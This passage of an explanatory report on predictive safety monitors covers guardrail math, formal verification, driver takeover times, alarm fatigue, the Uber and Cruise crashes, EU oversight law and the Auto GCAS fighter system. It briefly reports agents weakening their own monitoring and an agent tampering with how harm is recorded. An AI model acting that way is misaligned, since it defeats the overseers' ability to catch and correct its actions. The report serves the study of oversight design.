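The weighted average is 5.2%, so a monitor with a limit of 10% would allow the action. The cautious method instead uses the highest probability of harm given by any credible theory. It goes through the theories from most to least likely and counts each as credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight so far, including its own. (This α is not the false-alarm rate from conformal prediction.) With α = 0.2, theories A and B are credible and C isn't, so the highest credible probability of harm is 2%. With α = 0.05, C is also credible, so the figure rises to 40% and the monitor would block the action.

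Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm will never exceed the highest credible one. Unlike conformal calibration, the proof doesn't require conditions to stay the same, but it does require the true theory to be among the candidates.

One test of the method used a simple game in which a software agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and a reward above a certain limit caused an "explosion" that ended the game. The test began with 1,024 equally weighted theories. To be 95% sure of the bound, α would have to be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005, so even very unlikely theories would count. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely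 rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average.

The game also showed how small risks add up. A guardrail that used the true probabilities and limited the risk of an explosion to 10% per action still led to many explosions. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times in a row has a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A limit on each action is therefore not enough for an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

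Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from a working safeguard. They list six unsolved problems, including excessive caution, the difficulty of calculating the weights for realistic theories, and the risk that an agent learns to exploit errors in the estimate of harm. They also describe a case with two theories, one about when harm happens and the other about when somebody records it. Both fit the data equally well until the recording fails, and an agent could benefit from making it fail. If α is small, both theories remain credible, so the monitor could block a first attempt at tampering, provided that the specification counts tampering as harm.

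#### The objection that the world is too complicated

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain bugs but did not guarantee a successful landing. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, and about half of those missions have failed.

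Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data are missing too. A map of one millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, similarly describes modelling the biology as "wildly past the state of the art". The effects of a harmful chatbot reply may be even harder to simulate, since the developers can't know who will read it or what that person will do.

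Dickson's last objection is that, even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would have to confirm that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. That would take continual physical inspections.

One reply to the essay argues that Dickson attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because nobody has to simulate a human body to build a synthesiser that refuses to make certain known pathogens. That seems right, and it makes the problem much easier, because the machine only has to compare sequences against a list. But the guarantee then covers only the pathogens on that list, and the machine would still make a new virus that isn't on it.

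Steve Omohundro, whose proposal with the physicist Max Tegmark the essay also criticizes, replied in the discussion below it. He agreed with most of the specific points but not with the conclusion. He argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't need to verify whatever system already exists. He said physics already has precise laws for everything in ordinary experience, and each branch of engineering has models based on those laws. He added that an untrusted AI could supply a proof with each design or action, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the result.

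Other participants weren't convinced. One asked how anybody could prove that a program will never set off an unknown bug in a database server on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. The proof would need to cover every system that the program might affect. Another doubted that the laws of physics help much, because engineers choose different approximations for each problem and usually base them on measurements instead of deriving them from the fundamental laws. A third replied that the approximations are well understood and that engineers know what they leave out.

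Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson says that advocates want failure rates of zero, and that their claims would be more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does allow for a limit on the probability of harm, but this doesn't fully answer Dickson, because a limit that comes from a wrong model is wrong too. More capable AI won't settle the matter by writing better proofs either, because Dickson already expected AI to be good at that and thought the difficulty lay in building the models and collecting the data.

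The dispute is less stark for a live monitor, which only has to predict the effects of one action over a short horizon and can compare its predictions with what happens next. A guarantee with clearly stated assumptions seems achievable and useful where engineers control the surroundings, as on a laboratory bench or in a software sandbox, but Dickson's objection still looks strong where the harm depends on what strangers do with a piece of text.

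#### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try guaranteed safe AI in practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

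The plan has since changed a lot. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI. General AI models were improving faster than expected, and Dalrymple thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, Nora Ammann, now the director, wrote in a new programme thesis that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the money and effort would instead go towards making society more resilient. The first application in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* is cybersecurity, where AI could help prove that important software has no exploitable flaws.

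As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software, which would have been the most relevant to live monitoring. The first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later, with systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup. The programme's tools are also supposed to check during operation whether new observations still agree with the mathematical model.

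ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and doesn't say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. So the change isn't evidence that Dickson was right. But it moves the programme towards software, where Dickson expected formal verification to work best, and leaves the harder claim about physical systems with fewer tests.

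## Who or what acts on an alert?

The response to an alert can be anything from a line in a log file to a complete shutdown. These are the main options, from the weakest to the most forceful:

| Response | Time it needs | Harm it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | None, because the action goes ahead | The predicted harm happens, and perhaps nobody reads the log |
| Warn a person | Long enough for the person to notice, understand and act | Distraction, a panicked reaction, or less attention to the next warning |
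| Hold the action for approval | As long as the reviewer takes | Delay, which is dangerous if the action was urgent |
| Alter the action | Usually a fraction of a second | A new hazard if the prediction was wrong, and confusion if the AI plans its next step as though nothing had changed |
| Switch to a fallback | The monitor's latency plus the whole manoeuvre | An accident if the fallback doesn't suit the situation |
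| Shut the system down | Almost none for software, but a moving machine first has to reach a safe state | Loss of everything the system was doing, including anything that kept people safe |

A warning usually goes to a person, and the outcome then depends on how quickly and how well that person reacts. It can also go to the AI itself, as in VERID, though language-model agents sometimes ignore forecasts.

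### How long do people take to respond?

Most of the measurements come from automated driving. Some cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then alert the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the time from the alert to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 s, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

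The average takeover time is a poor basis for a design, because a minority of drivers take far longer. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, drivers took 3.98 s on average, but the slowest took 16.30 s. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites a study that found times from 1.9 s to 25.7 s in non-critical situations.

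In the vehicle example, an automatic response takes 0.3 s, and the monitor has to act at least 23.25 m from the obstacle. If a driver needs another 2.72 s to react, the warning has to come at 64 m. If the driver needs another 10 s, it has to come at about 173 m. At that distance, the AI would nearly always slow down or turn without intervention, so most warnings would be false alarms.

Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and not respond. Very late requests are no better. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 s of notice but most safely with 7 s. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long its current driver will need to take over and add a buffer. That seems sensible, though the prediction could be wrong.

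In road tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane. Few drivers could respond in that time unless they were already watching the road.

The danger often keeps growing after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads, in cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, it reached its minimum an average of about 1.2 s after the switch-off.

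A monitor's designers therefore have to allow time for the driver's manoeuvre as well as the reaction. The finding doesn't mean that the drivers did worse than the software would have done, because people tend to step in while a gap is shrinking, and it takes time to stop that. Many of the drivers also began to brake or steer before the assistance switched off, and they often acted without any request from the car.

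### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or recommends. A monitor can make it worse, because people may take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. FirstEnergy's operators did this in 2003 when their alarm software had frozen. In a related problem, automation complacency, people stop watching a system that nearly always works.

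Alarm fatigue has the opposite effect. After enough false alarms, people respond late, dismiss alerts without reading them or turn the sound off. The problem is familiar in hospitals, where bedside monitors often sound when nothing is wrong.

Even a good monitor can produce many false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and one of them is harmful. The monitor detects 95% of harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

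- **Real alerts:** 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a day
- **False alerts:** 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 a day

About 100 false alerts arrive for each real one, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time. Reading them properly, at three minutes each, would take about five hours a day.

Better detection would barely help, because 99% of alerts would still be false even if the monitor caught every harmful decision. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, because it would leave about ten false alerts a day. Designers can often do this by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful decisions.

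Raising the threshold can still stop more harmful decisions overall. Suppose it lowers detection from 95% to 80% but cuts a reviewer's load from 100 alerts a day to ten. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 30% of real alerts at the heavier load and 5% at the lighter one, the lower threshold stops 66.5% of harmful decisions and the higher one stops 76%. These reviewer error rates are invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own, for example by mixing in test alerts with known answers.

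A second automatic check can also sort the alerts before a person sees them. If it dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 95% of the real ones, about five false alerts a day remain and overall detection falls to about 90%. This only works if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The base rate also limits how forceful an automatic response can be. If a monitor raises a hundred false alarms a day, logging them causes almost no trouble, but an emergency stop for each one would make a vehicle unusable and possibly dangerous.

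### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo SUV. Uber's automated driving system was in control, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its final report:

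| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the pedestrian, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software changed the classification to "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle, first predicting that she would stay still and then that she would travel along the next lane |
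| 1.5 | The classification returned to "other", partly in the car's path, and the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The software classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It could no longer steer around her and recognised an emergency, which started a one-second suppression of braking |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The suppression ended, an alert sounded and the software planned a gradual slowdown |
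| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |
| 0 | The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 s after the impact.

The system detected the pedestrian more than four seconds before it recognised the emergency. It lost that time because the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. Without them, it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

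Uber had added the one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that braking hard for a false alarm could cause an accident. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the second began.

After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision within Uber's limits on braking, the software braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard merely to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

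When the suppression began, avoiding the crash already required a stronger response than Uber's limits allowed, though the car may have been capable of it. Based on the speeds the NTSB recorded, the car was then about 22 m from the point of impact. The police estimated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 m. Allowing for some delay in the brakes, full braking at that moment might have stopped the car just in time or left a slow collision. When the suppression ended, the car was only about 3.5 m from the point of impact.

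The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 s before impact and braked 1.4 s before impact, only 0.2 s earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations the car would have avoided her, because even a modest loss of speed gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The real result could have been worse, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was meant to work.

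That left the operator as the only safeguard. She had placed her phone at the bottom of the console, and records show it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down there. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times, so it's not surprising that a person would stop expecting anything to happen.

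The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

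Some accounts of the crash still follow the NTSB's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* (2018), which differs on several points. It put the first detection at about 6 s before impact and the recognition of the emergency at 1.3 s. It reported that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control and that the system was not designed to alert the operator, but did not mention a one-second suppression. It also included the operator's statement that she had been monitoring the system's screen and hadn't used her phones until after the crash.

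### Automatic responses and their thresholds

If there is no time for a person to act, the monitor has to act on its own, and designers have to decide how much evidence to require before it does. They can reduce false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.05 s and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Waiting for a third alarm adds only 0.1 s, and three false alarms in a row would have a one-in-a-million chance if errors in successive checks were independent, but they rarely are. If software mistakes a plastic bag for a child, it will probably make the same mistake 0.05 s later.

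Another option is to begin with a mild response while the check continues. Uber's system took no action during its one-second delay. In the vehicle example, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s travels 15 m during a one-second wait and then needs another 18.75 m to stop. If it brakes at 3 m/s² during the wait, it travels 13.5 m, slows to 12 m/s and can then stop in another 12 m. That saves more than 8 m, and if the alarm is false, the passengers only feel moderate braking.

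The monitor can also have separate thresholds for warning and acting. It warns the driver early, when a false alarm is only a nuisance, and intervenes when the driver has nearly run out of time to react. Some fighter aircraft work this way and pull out of a dive by themselves if the pilot doesn't respond.

As with Simplex, the monitor should return control only when the vehicle is well clear of danger. If it instead took over whenever the vehicle had less than 5 m of spare stopping distance and returned control as soon as it had more, slightly noisy measurements could make it switch back and forth. Successive readings of 4.8 m, 5.3 m, 4.9 m and 5.2 m, for example, would make it take over, let go, take over and let go again within a fraction of a second.

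If the monitor returns control only above 8 m, the same four readings cause just one takeover. Engineers call this gap between the two thresholds hysteresis. Designers can also require the vehicle to stay above 8 m for a couple of seconds before control returns. Both measures keep the fallback in control for longer, which is a problem if it drives clumsily or blocks traffic.

The AI should also make a new plan before it resumes, because its old plan depended on the vehicle carrying out an action that the monitor blocked.

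### When stopping is not enough

Shutting down or stopping is the last resort, but some systems can't do it safely. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. An insulin pump that stays off will eventually make its user ill from high blood sugar. A car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months or so before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. This explains why engineers hesitate to make a car stop whenever there is doubt, though it doesn't prove that needless braking caused those crashes, since rear-end crashes are common among ordinary cars too.

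Self-driving cars therefore often have a more elaborate fallback, which is to leave the traffic and park. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to a minimum.

Koopman's example is a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi had nobody on board. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 s after the impact, with her underneath.

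About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Staff at a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived with severe injuries.

According to Cruise, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A map error contributed, because the software didn't detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over was a reasonable fallback for the situation the software had identified, but staying put would have been far safer.

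A much cruder check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body was holding the car back, which made a wheel spin, and the software stopped the car when it detected the spin. Without this check, the robotaxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never detected that anyone was trapped, even though her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view the whole time.

Cruise described the initial collision as unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, citing the technical investigation Cruise commissioned. It found that the robotaxi would have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 s before impact. The robotaxi had also tracked her and the other car beforehand, but its software didn't account for the possibility that they might collide.

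Koopman mainly recommends that after a crash the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving, and move only when the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone under the car. He suspects that Cruise chose to move quickly because people had criticised its robotaxis for getting stranded and blocking traffic. A follow-up, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

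Stopping a car and restarting it should have different rules. An automatic system should be able to stop the car immediately, but after a collision it can usually wait for a person to look before moving the car again, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does little harm.

### Why the monitor must be independent

In Tempe, the component that recognised the emergency was part of the Uber software that had caused it. It relied on the same classifications as the rest of the software, so the same error delayed it. Volvo's system detected people independently and might have caught the error, but it was switched off.

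Even with separate sensors, one crash can stop both the monitor and the AI if they run on the same computer. The monitor and the switch that blocks actions therefore need their own hardware where possible, and the switch should require a fresh approval for each action. If the monitor freezes, the approvals stop and the switch goes to the fallback. If the switch instead allowed every action unless the monitor objected, a frozen monitor would leave the system unprotected without anyone noticing.

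A software agent may also be able to change its monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. Asking an agent to leave the monitor alone is much weaker than making it unable to interfere, so the agent shouldn't have permission to edit the monitor's settings or logs, or the list of actions that need approval. It also shouldn't be able to reach the outside world by a route that bypasses the switch.

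Hobbs and colleagues explain that making the safety mechanism independent of how the main controller works also saves engineers from verifying the mechanism again each time someone changes the controller. That matters for AI systems that developers update every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

But two independent systems can interfere with each other. Volvo and Uber gave this as their reason for turning off the Volvo safety features. Both sets of radar used the same frequencies, so each could have picked up the other's signals and produced false readings, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber solved these problems well enough to keep Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software drove. Designers should decide in advance which command takes priority.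 Taking the harder braking command is a reasonable default for a car, although it could go wrong if the other system is steering to avoid a collision.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

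- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Cutting the power to a moving machine wouldn't necessarily meet Article 14's requirement that a system can be brought to a halt in a safe state. But the article doesn't require a predictive monitor or set a response time. A stop button is of little use if a person has only half a second to press it, so a fast system would need automatic safeguards for human oversight to be effective.

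Requiring people to be aware of automation bias also seems a weak remedy. Uber's operator had completed three weeks of training and later refresher classes. Laux and Ruschemeier add in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt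 unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have to comply by 2 August 2030.

The same regulation took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate rules for machines. Cars and aircraft also have their own safety laws, so Article 14 wouldn't have applied directly to Uber's test car or Cruise's robotaxi, even in Europe.

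## Has predictive monitoring prevented harm in aircraft and medicine?

Fighter jets and insulin pumps provide some of the best evidence that a predictive monitor can prevent harm outside the laboratory. Pilots flew the jets and people programmed the pumps' insulin delivery rates, so neither monitor was checking an AI's decisions.

### How Auto GCAS works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force has used it on F-16s since 2014, and F-22s and F-35s now have versions of it. It is meant to prevent crashes in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft but the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. These crashes cause 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

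The jet carries a digital map of the terrain. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the software continuously compares a predicted flight path with the heights on the map. This is the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery manoeuvre from its present position, speed and attitude (which way it is pointing and banking). The software does nothing while that path clears the ground. As soon as the path touches the terrain profile, an autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 G until the jet is clear, then returns control to the pilot. This is the fallback check described earlier, with a person as the untrusted controller. The software doesn't have to predict what the pilot will do next, because it only simulates its own manoeuvre.

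The system has to simulate the manoeuvre instead of watching the altitude, because the height needed to recover depends on how steeply the jet is diving. As a rough calculation, suppose a jet dives at 45° and 250 m/s (about 560 mph) and needs one second to roll upright. It loses 177 m during the roll. It then pulls up at 5 G, of which about 4 G bends the flight path and the rest balances gravity. The path is roughly an arc with a radius of v² / (4g), or 1,590 m, so the jet loses another 1,590 × (1 − cos 45°) = 470 m before it is level. The whole recovery takes about 640 m of height, compared with about 1,010 m in a 60° dive at the same speed. An alarm at a fixed height of 800 m would therefore go off earlier than necessary in the 45° dive and too late to prevent a crash in the 60° dive.

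The F-22 nevertheless uses a fixed minimum altitude, which its pilots set and the software treats as an artificial floor, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The software must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
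2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions can reasonably come last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots can turn the system off, and they would probably do so if it kept interfering with their manoeuvres. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots' trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms.

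To learn how late the software should act, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort, and rate their anxiety. They used the results to set a "nuisance budget", the time between when an automatic recovery would no longer annoy the pilot and the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would still clear the ground. The software has to act within that time. Earlier efforts had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which has the same problem as an alarm at a fixed height.

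A gentler recovery would have to start sooner, so it would annoy pilots more by interrupting many more manoeuvres that they had under control. In the 45° dive, a 3-G pull-up would need about 1,110 m instead of 640 m. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that an acceptable intervention is "timely and aggressive".

Lyons and colleagues also explain why the Air Force didn't rely on warnings alone, as earlier systems had. Warnings are prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a conscious one may misunderstand them or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto GCAS gives pilots a visual cue as well, two arrows on the display that move together as an automatic recovery approaches. Test pilots liked the cue, but the researchers worried that pilots might use it to fly closer to the ground. Ho, Sadler and colleagues later interviewed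 Air Force F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) and found that the cue could change how they fly. A monitor can lose some of its benefit if people take more risks because they have it.

### The rescue of May 2016

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 G. The turn became a dive, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

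The student's instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed "two recover" ("two" was the student) at 12,500 feet, 11,000 and 9,000, with growing alarm. Voice warnings in the student's cockpit sounded "altitude, altitude" at about 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. At about the time of the third radio call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

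The student regained consciousness to the sound of the instructor's voice, saw the ground rushing up and pulled back on the stick. According to Thuloweit, the automatic recovery had already started. The instructor didn't know whether the student or the software had saved the jet until they watched a recording of the cockpit display after the flight.

### How many people has it saved?

The most recent dated count of Auto GCAS saves appears to be from November 2022. *Software Saves Lives* (Cremedas, 2022) reports that the system had saved 11 F-16s, that the Air Force Safety Center also credited it with saves in three F-22 incidents, and that 15 people were alive because of it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, which fits the F-16s alone if one of them had two people on board. Adding three F-22s with one pilot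 each gives 14 aircraft and 15 people.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the software, gives a lower figure. Its undated page, *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The figure is probably lower because, according to Popular Science, the company accepts only one of the F-22 incidents as a definite save. Adding one F-22 to 11 F-16s with 12 pilots would give Lockheed Martin's totals. However, the page describes all 12 aircraft as F-16s, so it may instead include a later F-16 save.

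#### Judging a crash that didn't happen

To count an event as a save, investigators must judge whether the pilot would have recovered without the software. They have no control group, because that would require letting unconscious pilots crash, so they reconstruct the event from flight data, mishap reports and interviews with the pilot.

The three F-22 incidents show why people can disagree about what counts as a save. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled the jet to a bank angle of 135°, three quarters of the way to upside down, and was diving at about 600 mph when the software took over. Everyone counts that as a save. In March 2021, a pilot looking for another aircraft during a practice dogfight dived towards the Pacific at about 800 mph. The software took over at 4,520 feet with the nose 42° down. If the jet was moving in the direction it was pointing, it would have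 hit the water about six seconds later. In December 2016, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled out without further help. The jet was at 1,540 feet and losing 9,400 feet a minute when the alert sounded, so without it the pilot would have had about ten seconds to notice the danger.

The Safety Center counts all three because it thinks the pilots didn't know they were in danger. Lockheed Martin, although it has a product to promote, counts only the Alaskan case, following a separate Defense Department analysis. The company says it lacked the onboard data to run the analysis it normally does for F-16s.

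Crash rates would be better evidence than a list of saves, because they would include the crashes that the software failed to prevent and account for hours flown. The history of Auto GCAS shows why hours flown matter. The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003, the pilot and physician Pete Mapes reviewed those data and found that they "did not have denominators". After adding hours flown, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

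Shapiro reports that the Air Force expected Auto GCAS to save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. By the Air Force's count, it passed that number within about eight years. The comparison is rough, but either the software works at least as well as its developers hoped, or investigators credit it with too many saves. The first seems more likely, because pilots had so little time to react in cases like the one over Arizona.

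### When Auto GCAS fails or gets in the way

The developers' tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the true failure rate in similar conditions, including working sensors, would very probably be below 0.2%.

On 6 May 2023, an F-16C with Auto GCAS crashed in South Korea. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the jet partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as it entered cloud. The power loss made its navigation data invalid. The main horizon display kept moving but was wrong, and the pilot got no warning of the error. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground, suffering minor injuries. The $29.4 million jet was destroyed.

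Auto GCAS had failed when the power was lost because it needed the same navigation data. A single fault therefore misled the pilot and disabled the monitor meant to protect disoriented pilots. The software was still probably right not to act. With a wrong horizon, it could have tried to recover the jet and flown it into the ground, and doing no harm takes priority over preventing collisions. To cover this case, the monitor would need its own source of attitude data and power supply.

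The published figures include the number of saves but not the number of needless recoveries. Ho and colleagues found that Air Force pilots generally trusted the system and that activations hadn't hurt its reputation. This suggests that needless recoveries are rare or easy to forgive, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

A related system for light aircraft had a high rate of unnecessary activations. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a version designed by NASA. In simulations of more than 60,000 dangerous situations, it prevented 98.5% of the collisions. They then replayed position data from more than 8,000 real flights to see when the software would have taken control. In over 30% of the flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once, mostly around airports. Some of these activations would have occurred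 during practice landings or training for emergency landings, and others would have been caused by errors in the recorded altitude.

Despite the 98.5% result, the researchers conclude that this monitor needs further tuning. The physics and the harm are the same as for the F-16, but light aircraft intentionally fly near the ground much of the time. Close to a runway, the flight path alone doesn't show whether the aircraft is landing or crashing. Tuning could mean turning the monitor off near runways, which the software was already meant to do in some cases, but that would also remove protection where many flights are at their lowest.

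### Insulin pumps that predict low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). Many wear a pump that delivers a slow background supply of insulin and gives extra doses at meals. Too much insulin makes glucose fall too far, which can cause confusion, seizures and unconsciousness. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is usually considered low.

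With predictive low-glucose suspension, an insulin pump forecasts glucose about 30 minutes ahead and pauses the background insulin if the forecast is too low. The forecast can be a straight line drawn from recent readings. If a sensor shows 110 mg/dL and the level has been falling by 1.5 mg/dL a minute, the forecast for half an hour later is 65 mg/dL, so the pump pauses insulin now. It resumes delivery when glucose starts to rise again.

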